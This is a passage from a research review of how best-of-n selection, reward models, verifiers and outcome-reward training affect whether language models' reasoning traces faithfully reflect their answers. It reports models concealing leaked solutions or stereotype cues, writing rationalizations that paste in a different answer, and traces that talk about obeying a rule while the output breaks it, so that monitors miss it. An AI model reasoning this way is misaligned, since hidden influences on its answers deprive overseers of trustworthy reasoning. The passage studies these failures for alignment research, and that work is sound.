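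Their most revealing result comes from a method they abandoned, in which a second model, the guide, received the correct answer and was supposed to write traces leading to it. In some runs, the guide instead learned to write almost the same trace as the ordinary model and paste in the correct answer at the end. For a question about the profit on a renovated house, its trace calculated a loss of $10,000, but its final answer was a profit of $70,000. In one run, the KL divergence between the two models was about 0.6 over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer, so knowing the answer had little effect on what the guide wrote before the last line. An answer check would accept the house trace, but a reader who followed the arithmetic would not find it convincing. Selecting traces by their final answer alone can therefore keep unconvincing rationalizations as well as convincing ones.

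### Reinforcement learning on final answers

Developers now commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each right answer. The model writes several traces per question, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether this also makes the model depend more on its reasoning. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, separately on each of 40 tasks, such as puzzles, geometry and matrix manipulation.

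They used two measures. *Causal importance* is a finer version of the editing test. The program cuts the trace after each token k, makes the model answer immediately, and records the probability pₖ of its original answer. It then compares this with the probability after the full trace, p_T:

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer before the reasoning as after it. *Sufficiency* is the share of traces from which another model can recover an answer without the question. The program deletes the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o mini then tries to follow the trace twice, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if both attempts give the same result.

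Training generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures reliably improved where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, but sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

A trace can have low causal importance and still be faithful, but low importance suggests that the model could manage without it. To test this, Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without written reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned in writing, and on average 5 points better. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned in writing did 18 points better. This supports the defenders' view that a model needs its written steps only when the problem is hard enough. It also fits the warning that rewarding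 right answers does not reward the model for using its trace.

The resulting traces were mostly not convincing rationalizations. On matrix manipulation, they shrank to general plans that named the operations without carrying them out. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle wrote only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the instructions in its prompt. Such traces neither influence the answer nor explain it, but they would mislead few readers. A selector that also rewards traces for looking like reasoning poses a greater risk of deception.

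The decline did not occur on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also ended with higher sufficiency on more tasks than the smaller one. Larger reasoning models trained on answer checks acknowledge planted cues more often than ordinary models do, so the effect of outcome training depends on the measure as well as the task. These results also do not transfer directly to best-of-n, because it cannot replace detailed traces with empty ones as training can.

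Yu and colleagues found two ways to prevent the decline. The first was to train the model on worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini before the reinforcement learning, which they tried on eight tasks where both measures had collapsed. With 64 solutions, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. The second was to add one of the two measures to the reward, which generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so they also tested a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. Even so, a trace could score well on both measures and still leave out a hint that shaped its steps.

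## Selection by reward models that read the whole response

An answer check gives two traces the same score if they end in the same answer. A reward model also reads the text before the answer, so it can change what users see in two ways. It may have an *answer preference*, giving higher scores to the answer a cue suggests. It may also have a *silence preference*, giving a higher score to the trace that leaves out the cue when two traces reach the same answer. These preferences produce the between-answer and within-answer parts of the selection gap, respectively.

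A reward model that prefers the cued answer can give users more silent traces even if it does not penalize candour. If nearly every trace that reaches the cued answer is silent, a selector that picks this answer will nearly always pick a silent trace. Ferreira and colleagues tested best-of-n, where the preference for an answer and the preference for silence both affect which trace is selected. Chua and Evans compared traces that give the same answer, which isolates the preference for silence.

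### Best-of-n with a forbidden cue

Ferreira and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, two tasks in which the prompt contained a cue and told the model not to use it. The first task had 254 multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt included a "math book" of three problems, two of them solved, and one of the solved problems was the question the model had to answer. The second task had 315 sentences that mention someone's occupation, such as toolmaker or dental assistant. The model had to choose between a male and a female pronoun in each sentence, and the prompt told it not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs.

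To measure how much the cue mattered, they also ran each question without it, replacing the leaked solution with the solution to an unrelated problem and the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". In one algebra problem, Roy has to take five tablets, one every 15 minutes. Without the leaked solution, the model multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75 minutes. With it, the model counted the first tablet at minute 0 and answered 60, as the leaked solution does, but presented the count as its own reasoning.

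They ran best-of-n for n up to 16 with two off-the-shelf reward models from the Skywork series. A larger Llama model judged whether each response acknowledged the cue. The table gives results for the larger reward model (27 billion parameters). The "cued answer" is the right answer in the algebra task and the stereotyped pronoun in the other task.

| Task | Prompt | Cued answer, n = 1 | Cued answer, n = 16 | Acknowledged, n = 1 | Acknowledged, n = 16 |
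|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | With cue | 75.2% | 93.6% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Algebra | Without cue | 56.4% | 78.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pronouns | With cue | 56.7% | 72.4% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Pronouns | Without cue | 49.1% | 51.5% | 9.8% | 8.1% |

In the algebra task, selection raised accuracy by 18.4 points when the prompt contained a leaked solution and by 22.2 points when it did not, so the gap between the two prompts narrowed from 18.8 points to 15.0. Much of the improvement probably came from the reward model recognizing right answers, however they were reached. The rise in accuracy, even with a fall in acknowledgement, is therefore not enough to show that selection favoured concealed cheating.

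The gap also had little room to grow, because accuracy with the leaked solution was already close to 100%. Without the solution, single responses were wrong 43.6% of the time, and adding it removed 43% of those errors. At n = 16, the model was wrong 21.4% of the time without the solution, and adding it removed 70% of the errors. For Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model with more room to improve, the gap widened from 11.8 points to 17.5 with either reward model. So the fact that the gap narrowed for the larger Llama model is poor evidence that selection made the leaked solution matter less.

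The fall in acknowledgement is harder to interpret. A drop from 2.7% to 1.7% is a drop from about seven responses to four, and the rates varied by nearly as much between repeats of the experiment. Acknowledgement also fell with the other reward model and with Llama-3.2-3B, so selection may well reduce it. But acknowledgement was already so rare that, even with many samples, a selector that accepted candid traces half as often as silent ones would lower the rate only from 2.7% to 1.4%.

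The pronoun task gives much clearer evidence that the reward model prefers certain answers. Selection raised the rate at which the model gave the stereotypical pronoun by 15.7 points when the sentence named an occupation, but barely changed it when the sentence named none. The gap between the two kinds of prompt widened from 7.6 points to 20.9. The reward model favoured stereotyped answers even though the prompt included an instruction to give unbiased ones.

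However, these totals show no sign that the reward model preferred answers that left the stereotype unacknowledged. Acknowledgement rose roughly in proportion to the number of stereotyped answers. If every acknowledgement came with a stereotyped answer, about 41% of those answers acknowledged the stereotype at n = 1 and 42% at n = 16. Users saw more unacknowledged stereotyping after selection mainly because they saw more stereotyping overall. The smaller reward model may behave differently, since acknowledgement fell to 20.1% when it made the selection.

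The acknowledgement figures for this task are also less reliable. The judge's labels matched human labels on 79% of a sample of 100 responses, compared with 95% in the algebra task, and most of its mistakes were labelling responses as acknowledgements when they weren't. It even labelled about a tenth of the responses to prompts that named no occupation as acknowledgements.

### Counting unfaithful responses one by one

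Overall rates can't show which responses depended on the cue, so Ferreira and colleagues also classified individual responses. They counted a response as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- It gave the cued answer.
- It did not acknowledge the cue.
- A response to the same question without the cue gave a different answer.

By this count, the percentage of unfaithful responses from Llama-3.1-8B rose consistently with n, in both tasks and with both reward models.

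The comparison behind this result is uneven, which weakens it as evidence that selection favours rationalizations. The response with the cue was the best of n, while the response without it was picked at random from 16. Suppose the cue has no effect and the model gets a question right in half of its runs. At n = 1, the response with the cue will be right and the one without it wrong a quarter of the time. If the reward model always finds a right response among the n, this rises to half. The count of "unfaithful" responses doubles, even though the cue influenced none of them.

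The problem is serious in the algebra task, where selection greatly improves accuracy even without the cue. It matters less in the pronoun task, where selection without the cue hardly changes the answers. The increase in the pronoun task is therefore more believable, though it could come entirely from the reward model's preference for the stereotyped answer. A fairer count would apply best-of-n to the prompts both with and without the cue. Isolating the preference for traces that don't mention the cue would also require comparing each selected trace with others that give the same answer.

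### Traces that give the same answer

Chua and Evans made that second comparison while trying to explain a difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the cue test with a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged the opinion's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base. The judge counted a trace only if it described the cue's effect on the answer, not if it just mentioned the cue.

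They suspected that reward models were part of the cause. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded right answers, whereas developers usually train ordinary chat models with reward models that read the whole response. To test whether such a reward model would penalize a response for admitting a cue's influence, they took questions on which a cue had changed a reasoning model's answer and sampled ten more responses to each. From these they took one trace that acknowledged the cue and one that didn't, both with the same answer. GPT-4o then rated each trace separately from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions.

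Leaving out ties, the silent trace won between 63% of the time (for Google's Gemini reasoning model) and 71% (for Alibaba's QwQ).

Chua and Evans did not run best-of-n, but the pairwise result allows a rough estimate of its effect. If half of the traces with a given answer are candid and there are no ties, best-of-2 would lower the candid share to 43.5% at the 63% win rate and to 39.5% at the 71% rate. Ties would make the effect smaller. Larger batches could make it stronger or weaker, depending on which kind of trace gets the very highest scores.

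The exact size of the preference is uncertain. In a breakdown for four of the cues, win rates range from 65% to 100%, and every rate is higher than the same model's overall rate. The samples were also small, and DeepSeek-R1 never produced both kinds of trace for one of the cues, a black square next to the supposedly correct option.

Length may explain part of the preference. When Chua and Evans replaced GPT-4o with a rule that always picks the shorter trace, the rule chose the silent trace 69% of the time for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek-R1 and 82% for QwQ. Candid traces tend to be longer, perhaps because the model argues for one answer, then mentions the cue and switches to another. A selector that penalizes length would therefore favour silent traces even if it ignored the content, while a reward model that has learned to reward length could favour candid ones.

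GPT-4o was also a substitute for a real reward model. It was not trained to predict human preferences between these responses, and it was prompted to judge instruction-following, which is only one of the things that real reward models score. Two of the cues came with an instruction not to be biased, so a trace that disclosed the cue's influence also showed that the model had disobeyed. The preference for traces that didn't disclose it was still strong for the professor's opinion and the black square, which came with no such instruction.

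### Whether the penalty is for candour or for breaking a rule

Ferreira and colleagues ran a similar test with a real reward model and got a different result. They had a larger Llama model write three responses to each of 200 algebra problems: a wrong one, a right one that didn't mention the leaked solution, and a right one that mentioned using it. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model then scored all three. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the right response that mentioned using them scored lower than the right one that didn't. When the prompt had no such rule, right responses scored highly whether or not they mentioned using the solution.

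In this test, the preference for silence appeared only when the candid response admitted breaking a rule. A reward model can reasonably mark down a response that says it ignored an instruction, but it is a problem that a response that ignored the instruction and hid it gets full marks.

Chua and Evans found a preference for silence even without a rule. The answers may explain the difference from the algebra test, where both responses were right. In Chua and Evans's pairs, the cue had usually led the model to a wrong answer, and the candid traces often included reasoning that supported the right one. In one trace, for example, Gemini picked the marked option "even though my calculation shows (A) is correct". A scorer could mark this trace down for contradicting itself, regardless of how it treats acknowledgements. The scorers also differed, so we can't yet separate the two explanations. That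 would require running the trained reward model on pairs with wrong answers and GPT-4o on pairs with right ones.

Acknowledgement is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness in these pairs, because a model can acknowledge a cue that did not change its answer. Across all questions with the professor cue, the cue had changed the answer in only 24% of the cases where Gemini acknowledged it, compared with 63% for DeepSeek-R1 and 68% for QwQ. The pairs came only from questions where the cue had changed the answer, which reduces this problem, but some of the ten new responses might have reached the same answer without the cue.

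The link between reward models and the gap of 59% to 7% is weaker still, and Chua and Evans call their own evidence indirect. A version of Llama-70B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces acknowledged the professor's opinion 48% of the time, compared with 8% for the original. It had not gone through reinforcement learning on answer checks, so a model can learn to acknowledge such influences just by copying candid traces. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning, reports that reinforcement learning after initial training can make reasoning less faithful. The type of reward is therefore only one possible cause of the difference between DeepSeek's two models.

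### Training on the selected pairs

Developers can also use a reward model's scores to create training data. Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training question and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the higher-scoring response in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely. After this training, the model's own outputs reflect what the reward model would have selected.

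The table shows how often the resulting responses were unfaithful, by the same three conditions as before. Here the same trained model answered with and without the cue, so the comparison is fairer than in the best-of-n count. "Single run" means always taking the most probable token, and "majority" means the result given by most of 16 sampled responses.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Algebra, single run | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, single run | Pronouns, majority |
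|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.4% | 27.6% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| Trained with the smaller reward model | 28.3% | 35.8% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Trained with the larger reward model | 24.8% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 26.0% |

In the algebra task, training with either reward model clearly increased unfaithful responses under majority voting. In the pronoun task, the larger reward model doubled the share of unfaithful responses, while the smaller one had no effect. The training method and the questions were the same, so this difference must come mainly from which responses each reward model preferred. A result for one reward model may therefore not hold for another.

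The trained model also became more dependent on the cue in most cases. With majority voting, the leaked solution added 26.4 points to accuracy before training and about 33 afterwards. The occupation raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 10.5 points before training. According to Ferreira and colleagues, this effect grew to 21.0 points after training with the larger reward model but fell to 7.9 with the smaller one.

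Acknowledgement of the cue sometimes increased. In single runs on the algebra problems, it rose from 1.6% to just over 4% with both reward models, though by less than the cue's effect on accuracy did. On the problem about Roy's tablets, one trained model wrote a trace that added up the times to get 150 minutes, found that this wasn't an option, and then concluded, "Thus, Tablet 5 will be taken in 60 min." This is almost word for word the last line of the leaked solution, but the trace mentions only "given data". A reader who had seen the prompt could easily spot the source, and anyone else would find the trace muddled, so it is unfaithful but not very convincing.

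Some of this effect may not depend on how the reward model scores the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained newer open models with rewards based only on the final output. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded the models for exceeding it. They learned to exceed it in every response, yet in their traces they still mostly discussed how to stay within it. Across three tasks, a language model that read the traces flagged only 18% of the responses that broke the stated goal. A reward that favours the cued answer can therefore produce misleading traces even when the traces aren't scored, and Ferreira and colleagues' training results don't show how much the silence preference added.

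### Newer models

A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the tendency to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones "faithfulness bias". The main evidence for it still comes from the paper by Ferreira and colleagues, which appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026 but tested models from 2024. No published study appears to have repeated its best-of-n experiment on a model released in 2026.

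Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the closest newer test in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They trained models of three to four billion parameters on problems with a hidden hint. In the mathematics problems, for example, the question's number was also its answer. They counted a right response as a shortcut if the model got the question wrong without the hint, and a wrong response as a shortcut if it followed a misleading hint. They assembled a pool with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with and without shortcuts. They scored the responses with two reward models from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series and accepted those above a threshold chosen to maximise the accuracy of the accepted responses.

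Among the accepted responses, accuracy exceeded the faithful share by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward models favour shortcuts, because the traces that justify a leaked answer often look more fluent. The gap alone doesn't establish this. Half of the pool was faithful, so a selector that picked out right answers regardless of whether they used shortcuts might accept responses that were 65% accurate and 50% faithful, a gap of 15 points. With the same accuracy and a gap of 9.4 points, the accepted responses would be 55.6% faithful, which is better than the pool. The reward models would favour shortcuts if less than 50% of the accepted right answers were faithful.

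Which text the reward model reads also matters more with newer models. Young found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged cues in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its final write-ups. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 95.5% and 72.5%. If a reward model scored GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning as well as its write-ups, the acknowledgement rate could fall a long way, whereas in the algebra experiment it started near zero and had little room to fall. The old results could therefore easily understate how much a reward model's preference for silence about cues would matter for a current reasoning model.

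All of these studies also use planted cues or hints, which a model can often describe in one sentence, such as "the professor chose B". If an answer depends on many small associations, the pool may contain no trace that gives the actual reasons, and so none for a reward model to reject.

### Telling the reward model what the cue did

If a reward model can't tell whether a response used the cue, a developer can check separately and add the result to the text. Ferreira and colleagues did this by comparing each response with one generated without the cue. When the comparison suggested that the cue had mattered, they appended a disclaimer before scoring, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

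They tried two rules for when to add it:

- The *difference rule* adds the disclaimer whenever the two answers differ.
- The *cue rule* adds it only if the answers differ and the response with the cue gave the cued answer.

The next table shows what best-of-16 returned for Llama-3.1-8B with the larger reward model. The last row shows the target, which is the result with the cue removed from the prompt.

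| What the reward model scored | Algebra, right | Algebra, acknowledged | Pronouns, stereotyped | Pronouns, acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 93.6% | 1.7% | 72.4% | 30.3% |
| With difference rule | 92.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 30.3% |
| With cue rule | 87.5% | 1.8% | 57.5% | 29.0% |
| Response only, no cue in prompt | 78.6% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 8.1% |

The cue rule closed 41% of the gap to the target in the algebra task and 71% in the pronoun task. The difference rule closed only 9% and 32%, probably because it also penalizes responses that moved away from the cued answer. With Llama-3.2-3B and the smaller reward model, the cue rule closed the whole gap in algebra, lowering accuracy from 89.2% to 71.4%, which is about the same as accuracy without the leaked solution.

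Neither rule made the selected traces much more likely to acknowledge the cue. Both rules depend only on the answers, so a trace that already acknowledged the cue could get the same disclaimer as one that left it out. The rules weaken the reward model's preference for the cued answer, but they give traces that acknowledge the cue no advantage over those that don't. Users would see fewer answers that depended on the cue, but the traces for those answers would be about as likely to leave it out as before.

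Adding the disclaimers to training reduced the share of unfaithful responses in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the pronoun task with the larger reward model and majority voting, the share fell from 26.0% to 11.1% with the difference rule and to 15.2% with the cue rule. Responses did become more candid in this task. The share of sentences for which most of the 16 responses acknowledged the stereotype rose from 7.2% after ordinary training to 19.0% with the difference rule and 10.3% with the cue rule. The algebra results were weaker, and in single runs with the larger reward model both rules slightly increased the share of unfaithful responses. When Ferreira and colleagues tested the algebra-trained models on 300 questions about software, the cue rule reduced the effect of a leaked solution by about two points in three of four comparisons and had no effect in the fourth.

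The rules also make mistakes, because a single comparison response is unreliable evidence of the cue's effect. If a model gets a question right in half of its runs, with or without the cue, the cue rule will add a disclaimer to half of the right responses even though the cue had no effect on any of them. Drawing several comparison responses would reduce these mistakes but take more compute. A harder limitation, which Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge, is that the developer must know what to remove from the prompt and be able to remove it cleanly. They suggest having one language model look for sensitive features in a prompt and another rewrite the prompt without them.

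Zhang and colleagues avoid the second prompt by using the model's confidence. After each step of a trace, their program makes the model answer immediately and measures how concentrated its probabilities are on a few possible next tokens. If the model is already confident near the start, the program treats the trace as a shortcut and appends a warning that the trace probably doesn't match how the model decided. Among responses the reward models accepted, this raised the share that were faithful by about 8% and kept accuracy about the same. The plain warning worked better than one that gave a probability. But a model can also be confident early because a question is easy, and for mathematics Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging problems. On easier questions, the program could lead a reward model to reject traces that used no shortcut.

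## Verifiers, confidence scores, beam search and tree search

Reward models learn what people prefer, so they can easily score a tidy trace above a candid one. Verifiers judge only correctness. Confidence scores use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of a trace, on the theory that it assigns higher probabilities to good reasoning. Developers use both in the hope of picking out sound reasoning, though both often fail at this. Even when they succeed, they select for valid reasoning, which may not be the reasoning that led the model to its answer.

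### Confidence scores and the order of the steps

A confidence score takes little extra compute because it needs no separately trained judge. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* proposes one called self-certainty, which is high when a model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. The hypothesis is that answers with higher self-certainty tend to be more accurate.

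In January 2026, two researchers tested whether such scores depend on the logic of a trace. They sampled 10 traces per question from Qwen, Llama and Phi models on five sets of mathematics, science and logic questions, and picked the trace with the best score. Besides self-certainty, they used log-likelihood (how probable the tokens were on average) and entropy (how widely the probability was spread). They then disrupted the links between steps and scored the same traces again. In one version, the scoring model couldn't use earlier steps when scoring a later one. In another, the sentences were in random order.

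The share of right answers among the selected traces hardly changed. For Qwen the average was 48.66% with intact traces, 49.41% with earlier steps hidden and 48.40% with shuffled sentences. Shuffling left Llama at 29% and raised Phi from 31.88% to 32.96%. A shuffled argument is usually no longer valid as written, so a selector that does equally well on shuffled traces is probably not selecting for validity.

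One reason for caution is that the averages combine larger rises and falls in accuracy. Shuffling Qwen's traces on GPQA cut self-certainty's accuracy from 52.0% to 44.4%, while shuffling Llama's traces on competition mathematics raised log-likelihood's accuracy from 21.0% to 29.2%. Stable accuracy also doesn't show that the same traces were selected, and the accuracy of a score that did no better than a random pick would look just as stable.

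Some of the figures look wrong, too. Qwen's selected answers were right 94% of the time on competition mathematics but only 36% on GSM8K, a set of much easier grade-school problems, which suggests a fault in how the experiment checked the GSM8K answers. In the paper's first version, four of the five baseline figures for Phi in the test that hides earlier steps repeat Qwen's. Phi appears to do worse with those steps hidden when measured against these figures, but not against the Phi baseline given elsewhere in the paper.

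The researchers propose a contrastive score that tries to isolate the links between steps:

contrastive score = R(y) − 0.5 · R̂(y)

Here R(y) is the ordinary confidence score of trace y, and R̂(y) is its score with the earlier steps hidden. A sentence that sounds fluent on its own raises both terms, so the subtraction removes part of its advantage, while a sentence made more predictable by the earlier steps raises only R(y). Selecting with this score instead of self-certainty raised average accuracy from 38.72% to 39.11%. Shuffling then lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, compared with 0.5 for self-certainty. The new score is a little more sensitive to order, but both differences are very small.

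The paper calls this "more faithful output selection", although it measured only whether the answers were right. A trace whose steps follow from one another could still be a rationalization. Confidence may even be a bad sign, since Zhang and colleagues treated a model's early confidence in its answer as a warning of a shortcut. A selector that rewards confidence could pick the same traces that their program flags. This needs a direct test, because their program measures confidence in the answer and the selector measures it over every token. If the prompt contains a professor's opinion, a trace that argues for the professor's answer may also become more predictable and so score higher, whether or not it mentions the professor.

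A selector can also use what happens inside the model. *Beyond Logits* scores traces by how strongly the model's internal representations change as it writes, because successful reasoning often shows a more concentrated pattern of changes. This weakens the critics' premise that a selector can use only a trace's text. But the score is based on signs of success, so it may also favour a run that succeeds by copying a leaked answer.

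### How many wrong steps verifiers accept

Many process verifiers approve nearly every step, even though they read each one together with the steps before it and so should catch a step that doesn't follow. Agrawal and colleagues report results for five verifiers on PRMBench, a set of solutions with labelled steps. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the acceptance rate for right steps divided by the rate for wrong ones.

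| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 1.2 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 2.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 2.0 |

Agrawal and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled solutions, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. A verifier trained to label each step separately is therefore trained mostly on correct steps, which biases it towards approval.

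With their formula for best-of-n, they prove that such mistakes put a ceiling on its accuracy. If p is the share of right solutions in the pool, α is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and it accepts every right one, accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If 400 of 1,000 solutions are right, and a verifier accepts all of those and half of the wrong ones, it accepts 400 right and 300 wrong solutions. Best-of-n is then right at most 57% of the time, however many samples it draws. If the verifier accepted only a tenth of the wrong ones, the maximum would be 87%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes the same point about resampling until a solution passes its tests, where more attempts don't lower the chance that an accepted solution is wrong.

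Wrongly rejecting right solutions does less harm if the verifier never accepts a wrong one. If it rejects half of the 400 right solutions, it still finds an acceptable one among 16 samples 97% of the time. Real verifiers make both mistakes, so their wrong rejections also lower the ceiling by lowering the acceptance ratio. GenPRM rejects almost half of the right steps, and its acceptance ratio is as good as GPT-4o's.

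The rates in the table are for steps, but the ceiling depends on rates for whole solutions. To convert between them, suppose all solutions have the same number of steps, a wrong solution contains one wrong step, and the verifier judges steps independently and accepts a solution only if every step passes. The other steps then cancel out, so the ratio for solutions equals the ratio for steps. If 40% of the solutions are right, the Qwen verifier's ceiling is about 48%, not much better than the 40% expected from choosing at random.

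To improve on this, Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen verifier on pairs of candidate next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same partial solution. The training minimizes

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the verifier's scores for the right and the wrong step. It therefore teaches the verifier to rank the steps, not to give each one an absolute grade. Many of the wrong steps are really later steps from the same solution that appear too early, such as the final root of an equation before the simplifications that lead to it. This made it possible to create about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

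After retraining, the verifier accepted 47.1% of wrong steps on PRMBench, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of right steps, up from 4.3%. Under the same simple assumptions, the ceiling rises from 48% to 55%. On a second benchmark, ProcessBench, a combined score for right and wrong solutions barely changed on competition problems (77.2 before, 77.0 after the last stage of training) and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems.

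Agrawal and colleagues also report that the retrained verifier improved final answers by up to 33% in what they call best-of-n and by up to 22% in guided beam search. Both tests used a weighted vote to choose the answer, so the ceiling for best-of-n doesn't strictly apply to them.

These gains all concern correctness, and the retraining might even penalize some candid traces. A model that already has the answer may state it first and then look for a derivation, which tells the reader something true about how the answer arose. The retrained verifier has learned to mark down a result that appears before its derivation, so it would tend to give a higher score to a trace that presents the same result as a discovery at the end. Nobody has tested this, but a rule that improves validity could hide a rationalization in this way.

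### Verifiers that learn from flawed solutions

Labelling individual steps is expensive, so developers often train a verifier on whole solutions and count any solution with a right answer as a good example. Uesato and colleagues found that such training can still teach a verifier to favour sound steps in mathematics. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) studied a harder case, StrategyQA. Its questions require several facts but have yes-or-no answers, so a random guess is right half the time.

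Their generator, Llama-2 7B, gave the right answer in 59% of its solutions. GPT-4, which was given the relevant facts to check against, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those. About 11% of all solutions therefore had both a right answer and reasoning that GPT-4 judged valid. GPT-4's judgments agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on a sample of 100, but it was sometimes too strict. The researchers found no error in 3% of the rejected StrategyQA solutions they examined, and in up to 10% of those from other datasets.

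Kawabata and Sugawara then trained verifiers on three kinds of "good" example: wrong solutions with the final answer replaced by the right one, solutions with right answers whatever the reasoning, and solutions with right answers that GPT-4 had also found valid. Each verifier had to choose among five solutions: one valid, two with a right answer but flawed reasoning, and two with a wrong answer. The verifier trained on wrong solutions with replaced answers chose the valid one about 20% of the time, no better than chance. The one trained on valid solutions did much better than the one trained on right answers whatever the reasoning. When Kawabata and Sugawara gradually replaced examples chosen only for their right answers with valid ones, the verifier chose valid reasoning more often, but it chose right answers about as often as before.

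That last result shows that two verifiers can deliver equally many right answers and still give users very different reasoning. Judging a selector only by its accuracy would miss this difference.

Since validity labels from GPT-4 are costly, Kawabata and Sugawara also tried a method called REPS. For each training question, Llama-2 compares eight solutions with the right answer in a knockout tournament, five times per match, and the winner becomes a training example. The resulting verifiers chose valid reasoning more often on StrategyQA, on ARC (school science questions) and on DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic):

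| Dataset | Valid solution chosen, ordinary training | Valid solution chosen, REPS | Right answers, ordinary training | Right answers, REPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 38.9% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| DROP | 36.0% | 40.9% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| StrategyQA | 30.1% | 39.0% | 67.1% | 67.3% |

Even the ordinary verifiers picked the valid solution more often than the 20% expected by chance, so training on right answers helps somewhat with recognizing validity. But on StrategyQA they failed to pick the valid solution 70% of the time.

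Kawabata and Sugawara's most relevant result for selection is that larger tournaments, with up to 64 candidates and up to 20 comparisons per match, produced longer winning solutions, and verifiers trained on those solutions became worse at finding valid reasoning. All the candidates in a tournament had the right answer, so the effect comes from selecting among solutions that share an answer. This fits the critics' expectation that strong selection rewards reasoning for looking good, in this case for being long. However, they measured the effect indirectly, through the trained verifiers, and used a model that is now very old.

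These results concern validity. If Llama-2's answer depends on a false claim about history and its trace states that claim, the trace is invalid but can still be faithful.

### Whether larger pools make verification easier

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found that a verifier did better with a larger pool of solutions, even though a larger pool contains more plausible mistakes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions per question, then graded each one up to 50 times. On 15 problems from the AIME competition, picking the solution with the best average grade gave 8 right answers, compared with 4 for a majority vote. On one problem, only one solution reached the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the wrong answer, 1. The correct solution got a grade of 98%, and none of the 124 got more than 36%.

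Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one solution is correct, which alone would raise accuracy. To remove that effect, Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions where the pool already contained a correct answer. Accuracy still rose with the size of the pool. They explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also rigorously and completely written, which makes it easier to verify.

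This is good evidence against the idea that drawing more samples must favour convincing mistakes. It is less reassuring about faithfulness, because if a model can copy a leaked answer, a larger pool is also more likely to contain a rigorous derivation of that answer, which the verifier will approve just as easily.

Zhao and colleagues found chains of thought harder to verify than conventional mathematical writing, so the grader first rewrites each solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs. The rewrite could supply a missing step or drop a remark about a hint. The grade therefore depends partly on whether the solution can be turned into a proof, which is useful for finding right answers but is little evidence of how the model reached them.

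### How selecting steps differs from selecting finished traces

Best-of-n can only choose among traces that the model completes unaided, whereas step-level search can steer the model towards traces it would rarely write. Suppose a derivation has five steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. A single trace is entirely right 3% of the time. Best-of-4 generates 20 steps and, with a perfect verifier, finds a right trace 12% of the time. Step-level search can use the same number of generated steps to sample four candidates for each step of the derivation and keep a right one if there is one. Each step then succeeds 15 times in 16, so the whole derivation is right 72% of the time.

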